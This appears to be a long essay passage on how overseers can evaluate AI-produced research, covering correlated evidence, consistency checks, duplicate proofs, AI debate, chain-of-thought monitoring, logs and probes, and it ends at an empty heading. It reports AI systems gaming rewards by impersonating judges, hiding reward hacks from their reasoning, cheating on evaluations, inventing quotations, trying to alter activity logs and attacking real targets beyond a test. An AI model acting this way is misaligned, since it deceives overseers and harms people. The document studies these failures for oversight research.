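Studies can share errors, just as judges can. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI system has written ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. All ten may rely on the persona selection model, a theory that training a chatbot selects one of the many characters the underlying language model has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong, even if every experiment was sound. A reader who treats the papers as independent would therefore be too quick to conclude that scheming is very unlikely.

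Invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose the overseer starts with a 20% chance that the successor is scheming and a 90% chance that the theory is right. If the theory is right, each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result when the successor is safe and 40% when it is scheming. If the theory is wrong, the chance is 80% in both cases, so the results are no evidence of whether the successor is scheming. All ten papers have reassuring results.

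Each paper seems to have a likelihood ratio of 2, and multiplying ten of them gives 1,024, which would cut the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. The correct ratio allows for the possibility that the theory is wrong:

$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.9\times0.4^{10}+0.1\times0.8^{10}}\approx 9.9$$

This leaves the chance of scheming at about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. More papers based on the same theory could never push the ratio past 10, but a test that raised the overseer's confidence in the theory from 90% to 99% would bring the ratio for the same ten papers to about 91.

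Computer science recently had a similar case on a much larger scale. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is roughly that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume this or something stronger. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the hypothesis is false. The 800 papers had never been 800 pieces of evidence for it, but they stated their assumption openly, so researchers can tell which conclusions to revisit. Nobody could do that with the ten safety papers until someone noticed what they had in common.

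Bowkis and colleagues trace such overlaps to three sources: AI agents with the same weights or training, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that uses the same methods and concepts. Some overlaps are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique for inspecting a model's internals. The formula for the effective number misses others because it includes only overlaps between pairs. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, there are three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third, so the three facts carry only as much information as two.

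Correlations can also change abruptly. Many papers might rely on the assumption, true at first, that a model cannot deliberately influence its own training. If a later model learns to do so, all of those papers become unreliable at once. The overseer could not have predicted this from a correlation measured on earlier models.

### What contradictions reveal

If a system's answers contradict one another, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used such contradictions to find mistakes on tasks where people could not judge individual answers. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and later get worse, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a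 felony to the defendant's criminal record.

A contradiction can also show the minimum size of an error. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it will not, the two answers add up to 120% instead of 100%. At least one of them must be off by 10 percentage points or more, whatever the true probability is.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed this idea further in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured inconsistency by how much money someone could be sure of making by betting against a model's forecasts. Models that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate once the answers were known. This is encouraging because the overseer can measure consistency immediately but may have to wait years to find out whether a forecast was right. However, nobody had trained these forecasters to be consistent, and doing so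 could weaken the correlation.

The same reasoning sets a minimum error rate for GPT-5.4 as a judge of novelty. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs of ideas when the question was worded differently. If one idea in each pair was more novel than the other, GPT-5.4 was wrong at least 27.9% of the time, averaged over the two wordings.

Some checks depend on judgement as well as logic. The rules of chess settle whether two boards are equivalent, but saying that a felony should never help a defendant get bail is a judgement about the law, though an easy one to accept. In a new field, the overseer may not know which answers ought to match. Comparing a research paper with the records of the work it describes, as Welleck's study did, is safer because a reader needs little knowledge of the subject to see that two numbers differ.

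Passing such checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose a reliable system passes a set of checks 95% of the time and an unreliable one passes 70% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the system is unreliable by six, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is reliable by less than 1.4.

A system can give consistent answers that are all wrong. KataGo, the Go program that misjudges large rings of stones, would probably misjudge the mirror image of such a position too, so comparing the two judgments would not reveal the error. Similarly, an honest chatbot and a competent liar would both deny deceiving anyone, however the question was phrased.

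Developers can also remove contradictions without removing errors. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. A chess engine that averages its evaluations of each board and its mirror image would pass every mirror test, even when it is wrong about both boards. The overseer should therefore keep some of her checks secret and test for kinds of contradiction that the developer did not train against.

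### Two proofs on the same day

A second team that reaches the same result provides a different kind of agreement, because it has redone the work rather than just given an opinion on it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979.

The conjecture concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with $a, b$ in the first row and $c, d$ in the second, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For an $n\times n$ table $A$, the general formulas are

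$$\det(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)},\qquad \operatorname{perm}(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

Both sums run over every way $\sigma$ of choosing one entry from each row and column, and they differ only in that half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. There are fast methods for computing determinants. Proving VP ≠ VNP amounts to proving that there are none for permanents, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must eventually outgrow every fixed power of $n$. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many experts considered such a proof a precursor to settling whether P equals NP, which remains open.

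The two proofs reach slightly different lower bounds on the number of operations. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives them as $\exp(\Omega((\log n)^{4/3}))$ for Anthropic's proof and $\exp(\Omega((\log n)^{5/4}))$ for OpenAI's, where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". Any fixed power $n^k$ equals $\exp(k\log n)$, and both exponents eventually exceed $k\log n$ for any $k$, so either bound is enough to rule out a polynomial number of operations.

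It is harder to say whether these count as two independent discoveries. OpenAI's release came 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese press report on the two companies' files. OpenAI says it had the result on 6 November but has published no evidence of this, and it leaves the question of priority to mathematicians. The release times are weak evidence of when each company made its discovery, because a company with a finished proof has good reason to publish it once a rival has done so.

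OpenAI is unlikely to have copied the proof after Anthropic's release. OpenAI's Lean code is 440,000 lines long, compared with 73,000 for Anthropic's. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem grew by about 49,000 lines an hour, and at that rate, OpenAI's code would have taken about nine hours to generate. OpenAI's paper also proves a bound for circuits that only approximate the permanent, although its Lean code does not cover that bound.

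The two arguments are nevertheless related. Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques look similar, with both proofs using a difficult form of compression followed by diagonalisation, a classic way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's argument splits the problem into two cases, and handles one using the rank of matrices and the other using diagonalisation. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

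Some similarity is to be expected, since both companies' models learned from the same mathematical literature. The two efforts were also not entirely separate, because the more than one hundred works cited in Claude's paper include a manuscript by OpenAI. That citation does not mean that Anthropic had seen OpenAI's proof.

### What a second discovery adds

Lean checked every step of both VP ≠ VNP proofs, so the second adds almost no evidence that the first is valid. It adds more evidence that the formal theorem correctly expresses VP ≠ VNP. If two teams wrote their formal statements separately, a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other, and someone could use Lean to check whether the statements are equivalent.

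The proofs against the Exponential Time Hypothesis show how this safeguard can fail. Both companies' papers gave running times for an ordinary computer, but both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine. Anyone who compared the two Lean proofs would have found that they agreed. Novaknown reports that an outsider, Carlos Toledo, noticed the gap on the day of release and, eleven days later, announced checks that closed it for both proofs. Claude agents wrote much of the repair, so the outside check was not independent of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had also reviewed its Lean proof with copies of the models that wrote it.

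Rediscovery matters more when no computer has checked the argument. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes how two groups of cryptographers submitted proofs of the same result on the same day in July 2026. The result concerns a way of encrypting a message in quantum states so that nobody can split the encrypted message into two copies that would both reveal the original once the key was known. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student who had failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier, directed an AI system in two-hour stretches. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai used software built to help AI models propose and criticise solutions.

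Both groups relied on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and credited it with the central ideas. Ragavan and Sahai had also heard the question at the same institute that month. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned correctly, since it could have made the same mistake both times. The people who checked the two papers provide better independent evidence.

Goldman's formula for a second expert measures the difference. Suppose a second attempt would produce a convincing proof 60% of the time if the claim is true. If the claim is false, a separate team with its own methods might still produce a convincing proof 2% of the time, which gives its success a likelihood ratio of 30. A second run of a model that has already produced one faulty proof might produce another 40% of the time, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. These figures are invented, but the overseer could estimate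 real ones by giving the model false statements and counting how often separate runs claim to prove the same one.

She also needs to know how many other attempts failed. A second proof is most valuable when it uses a different argument, because a faulty step in one proof then cannot undermine the other.

In patent law, near-simultaneous invention is instead treated as a sign that the step was within ordinary skill. Human researchers had failed to prove VP ≠ VNP for 47 years, so the two proofs do not show that it was easy for them, but they do suggest that by November 2026 more than one company's AI could prove it. If the second proof was copied from the first, it would show neither that the theorem was correct nor that it had become easy to prove. If it was independent, it gives an overseer more reason to rely on the theorem, but it is also evidence against Anthropic's system having abilities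 that its competitors lack.

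## Judging a claim by how it survives debate

When two AI systems agree, an overseer has to ask whether they share a mistake. She can also have them argue against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Developers can use the verdict to assess a single claim or to reward the winner in training. The judge may be much less capable than the debaters because she only has to follow a dispute about one part of the work.

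### A dispute about one function

Suppose an AI system has written a large change to a company's software. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate about such a program might go, with one debater defending the code and the other reviewing it:

1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
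2. The coder traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library function, and says that this function does not behave as the coder claims.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer answers that the company's live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

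The judge can look up the version in a minute. That check is direct assessment, but nearly everything else she concludes is indirect. If the versions match, she knows only that this objection failed. The reviewer could have attacked any line and chose this one, so she infers that the rest of the program works. If the versions differ, the function might still behave the same way in both, but a coder who knew that could have said so.

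Surviving a debate is stronger evidence that a program is sound when the reviewer is better at finding faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reviewer wins against 5% of sound programs. If it also exposes 90% of faulty ones, a sound program is 9.5 times as likely to survive as a faulty one (0.95/0.10). If it exposes only 30% of them, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4 (0.95/0.70). The debate could look the same to the judge in both cases, so to find out which ratio applies, she has to test the reviewer on programs with faults she already knows about.

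Judging a claim by how it survives debate relies on what Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification, so his warning about skilled debaters applies. Using two copies of the same model removes part of this problem, since neither side is the better debater. But one side may still have the easier job, such as when the wrong answer fits what the judge already believes. Narrowing the dispute until it reaches something the judge can check gives her stronger protection. Goldman's novice, listening to two experts, usually can't make them do this.

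### Why the honest side should win

Debate rests on the hypothesis that lies are harder to defend than truths. If a conclusion is false, either at least one of the claims supporting it is false or the conclusion doesn't follow from them. An opponent who attacks that flaw forces the liar to defend it with more claims, which have the same weakness, until the flaw is plain enough for the judge to see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) concludes from this that debaters who play optimally should never lie.

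Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument is six layers deep, there are a million claims at the bottom. The debaters follow one path down, and the judge has to assess only the single claim they reach.

Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one side's proof can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which researchers believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes questions such as who wins certain board games when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can write a short proof that covers every possible reply, but two perfect players can play one game and the judge can see who wins.

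Their first experiment used a judge program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When debating agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The task was very small, and the agents could not misreport the pixels they showed the judge.

The theoretical result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the false claim.

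### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*) ran debates on physics problems with people as debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this in debates between AI systems, the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the statement and doesn't know how the debate continued.

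Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault. They illustrate the problem with a large number used in cryptography. Another example is $2^{67}-1$, which mathematicians knew was not prime long before Cole found its factors in 1903.

In a debate in 1900, a dishonest debater could have claimed that this number is prime. A number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 12.1 billion. The dishonest debater could therefore have made two claims: that there is no factor up to 100 million, and that there is none between 100 million and 12.1 billion. The second is false, because 193,707,721 is a factor, but nobody in 1900 could have said which claim to attack. The honest debater could only have insisted that one of them must be wrong, and the dishonest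 debater could have said the same about the honest side's proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think their factoring example would cause real trouble, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the honest proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two of the honest ones had around 30 claims when less than half of each argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims. If an argument depends on 30 independent claims all being true, a judge who is 99% sure of each should be 74% sure of the conclusion, but only 29% sure if she is 96% sure of each.

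Spot checks don't help much either, because 20 random checks will miss a single wrong step among 1,000 about 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if it is small enough that someone could find any flaw in it, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

One way to avoid this problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. This protects the honest side, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the coder in the earlier example would then have to document how and why every piece of the program works.

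### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose prover-estimator debate, which changes who has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

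In the debate about Cole's number, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. The conclusion needs both to be nearly certain, so the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is too low. A prover who cannot find the factor has no reliable way to tell which one to dispute, so the estimator wins without having found the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, defeat a dishonest prover using computation comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can defeat any estimator, but only if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of the claims it rests on.

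Even a correct argument can be unstable. Suppose one has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%. If the doubts are independent, the probability of the conclusion is only 37%, and the prover would struggle to show that any single figure should have been 100%. Long mathematical proofs are unstable in this way, though an overseer can check those with a proof checker. An argument from many overlapping software tests is more stable, because a little doubt about each test hardly matters. The protocol is designed to reject true claims with unstable arguments so that it does not accept false claims. An overseer should therefore treat a prover's victory as good evidence that the claim is true, but a defeat as only weak evidence that it is false.

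The guarantees also assume that people answer the smallest questions correctly and that training leads the two systems to play well. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts. The systems settled into exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or into uninformative exchanges, and did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can reach, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. But their models had only one billion parameters, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. The result shows that the theory's assumptions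 do not hold automatically in practice, but it is weak evidence about how capable models would behave.

### What happened with real judges

Early experiments mostly used reading comprehension questions. The debaters could see a long story, but the judge could see only what they quoted from it. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Longer ones in 2023 made judges more accurate than consultancy did. Consultancy is the usual comparison, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive.

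That contrast was partly an artefact. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge agreed with a lone adviser about 90% of the time, which made it too easy to exploit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge, and the judge's accuracy still rose as the debaters became more skilled.

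A judge who cannot see the story may benefit from debate simply because the debaters show her the right quotations. Another study from 2024, by Kenton and colleagues, removed this advantage by using problems in mathematics, coding and logic that the judge could see in full. On these problems, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This result is more relevant to an overseer who can see the AI's work but cannot follow it.

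Two later studies measured what people believed before and after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known facts about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Their debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words.

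| Study and judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | One adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

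Debate helped people in both studies, and a lone adviser did not. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, about half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up after hearing an adviser argue for the wrong one. The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A judge who is right 58% of the time, whichever answer is true, gives verdicts with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. At 70%, the ratio is 2.3. These are improvements on very weak evidence, but an overseer could not safely accept important work on the strength of either.

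When Carro and colleagues pooled several human judges' answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Neither voting nor discussion significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself, even when the correct minority had been more confident.

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but it fits a wider pattern in which debate often fails to help AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the reason. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, debate beat one-sided advocacy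 by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked the solution less often when it had a critic to summarise it. This explanation is provisional because it rests on only five pairings, but an overseer can test both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues also found that dropping the later rounds of argument did not worsen the results, so a single critique may be enough for models not trained to debate.

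Debate is not always the best format for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements together. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but was about 3% worse for stronger judges, who may learn more from watching the models argue. The comparison between weaker and stronger judges used one pair of models.

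### Training the debaters to win

Most of those debaters had not been trained to persuade a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind added such training. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model's verdicts as its only reward, and withheld the correct answers so that they could check its solutions against them.

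Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, the solver didn't develop this trick, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because an overseer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

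Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for defeating the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded. Its objections are therefore almost no evidence that a solution is wrong unless the judge can confirm them. With no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think training by debate will probably produce players that fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

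With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. This need not conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies add nothing, since untrained critics may give the other side less to rebut.

These results all come from problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments when there is no definite answer, as in much of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues also question using debate for overall safety assessments, because existing protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share errors.

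People can be manipulated too. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI-written debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 14 points, and the study kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge. The two sides never both used a device in the same debate, though two trained debaters presumably would. That might cancel the advantage, but it would not help the judge find the culprit.

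### What beating the champions shows

The best evidence of AI's power to persuade comes from one-sided conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchange messages with an AI or a person arguing for it, and then rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

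The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points. In a related experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

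The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of checkable factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners barely noticed when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

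The policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiment does not show how often AI can persuade people of something false. But it gives an overseer a strong reason not to rely on her own impression after an AI system has explained why its work is sound. She is then in the same position as those listeners, or as the people in Rahman and colleagues' study who heard only one adviser. Arguing back is unlikely to be enough if coached champions could not match the AI's persuasiveness.

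Debate may still work, because in a two-sided debate the opponent is equally persuasive and has a reason to point out false claims that the judge would miss. Word limits can also remove the advantage of writing more, as they did for Kenton and colleagues' critic, though they leave less room to explain a subtle error. There is little direct evidence from two-sided contests between AI and people. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of its 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters, but the raters judged who debated better, not who was right.

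An opponent solves only part of the problem, however, because a judge who cannot recognise a false claim may also be unable to recognise a false accusation, as the invented quotations in the DeepMind experiment showed. If the debate about the company's software had stopped at the coder's appeal to the documentation, the judge would have had to decide which side sounded more convincing. She avoided this only because the next reply gave her something to look up.

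## Evidence about the system and how the work was made

An overseer who cannot tell which debater is right can instead examine the AI system that produced the work. She can ask what its developer trained it to do, read the records it left, learn what researchers can detect inside it, and find out whether anyone at the company understands the result. Such evidence revealed shortcuts taken by Anthropic's research agents that did not show in their scores. But most of it comes either from the system whose work is in doubt or from the company that wants the work accepted.

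### What the system gains from approval

Goldman's novice asks whether an expert has something to gain. For an AI system, the closest equivalent is what its training rewarded. If the developer rewarded proofs that passed a computer check, training gave the system no incentive to be persuasive. If the developer rewarded papers that reviewers liked, the overseer should give less weight to reviewers' approval, since the system was trained to win it.

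An evaluator can rarely tell from the finished work what a system was rewarded for in training, so she has to ask the developer, who may not want to answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information among the commercially sensitive facts the company cannot publish. Even a full answer would not cover everything the system learned, because a system may learn something nobody meant to teach it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. No developer wants a system to cheat, but one trained to finish tasks earns the same reward for undetected cheating as for honest work.

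Developers also look for signs that a system is trying to get a good grade rather than do the task well. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. OpenAI measures metagaming from what the model writes, so its figures leave out any that the model doesn't write down.

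### Written reasoning

Leading models usually write out their steps before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight* (2026) that this text is currently the most informative signal for monitoring. An overseer reading it may find a plan to take a shortcut, or a doubt that the finished paper leaves out. Developers typically have a second AI model read the text along with the system's actions, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

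A model's written working is most reliable when the task is too long for the model to do without it. People usually need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, so an onlooker can follow each step, but they can multiply 6 by 7 in their heads. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. Earlier models solved problems that take strong competition students about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that take them about 40, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same team had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

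A model may therefore no longer write down a plan that it once had to. According to OpenAI's safety report on Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the model often writes shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the news outlet Axios it had not intended this. In an essay quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

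The reasons a model gives when it writes out its reasoning may not be the ones that drive its behaviour. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results.

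An overseer who had read only the reasoning might have thought the attack was an honest mistake. Asking directly showed that it was not, and she can use the same method in other cases. For example, if a system writes that it dropped an experiment because the data were faulty, she can show the data to a fresh copy of the system and ask whether they are faulty.

Training can also make a model's reasoning text a less reliable guide to its behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a small experimental run in which the reasoning text affected the model's reward. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, but words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so counting those words would have wrongly suggested that hacking was declining. The share of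 hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without the reasoning text, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If honest work never mentions a hack and the overseer notices every mention, reasoning that mentions no hack has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.112, or about 9, in favour of honest work at the start of the run. By the end, the ratio is less than 3. An overseer should therefore ask whether the developer trained on the reasoning text before she treats the lack of a mention as reassuring. A written plan to cheat is still strong evidence, since a model has little to gain from inventing one.

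### Logs

Logs record the commands a system ran, the files it opened and the answers it submitted. Reviewers can use them to answer questions they couldn't answer from the finished paper alone, such as how many runs came before the one it reports.

However, a log can reveal misconduct only if a recorded action looks wrong. One of Anthropic's agents was caught because it ran a program to get the answer it was supposed to predict. A system that always chose the experiment most likely to give a reassuring result would leave a log of only ordinary experiments. Taylor and colleagues regard monitoring actions alone as a minimum, but not sufficient.

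The volume of activity also makes checking difficult. Axios reports a researcher's view that agents now generate more activity than people can realistically monitor without more AI. An AI monitor may share the blind spots of the system it monitors.

Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents have left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning because current systems are still fairly bad at concealment. He argues that people should nevertheless treat these records as untrusted and protect the systems that store them as carefully as any other critical security equipment. This precaution is reasonable, since OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own activity. The agents were open about this in their reasoning, and outside evaluators found no sign that any agent had succeeded in altering its reasoning. An overseer should prefer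 logs from a machine that the AI system could not write to.

### Reading internal states

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it works. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small statistical classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that accompanies false statements. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have started to use probes in some products, but that more advanced methods are still experimental and not ready for general use where safety depends on them.

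A probe might detect something the model never writes down, but its accuracy is hard to check. To build a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, and most of the ones they can label with confidence are lies they told the model to tell. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise the instruction or the style of the examples rather than lying itself. Researchers won't know how accurately it detects lies that a model tells for its own ends until they catch enough of those lies by other means.

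Anthropic has used readings of its models' internals to study whether they know when they are being tested. An investigator with tools for taking these readings reviews the transcript of each test, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The scores depend on the judge's opinion of what caused the choice, and Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

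### When the system recognises the test

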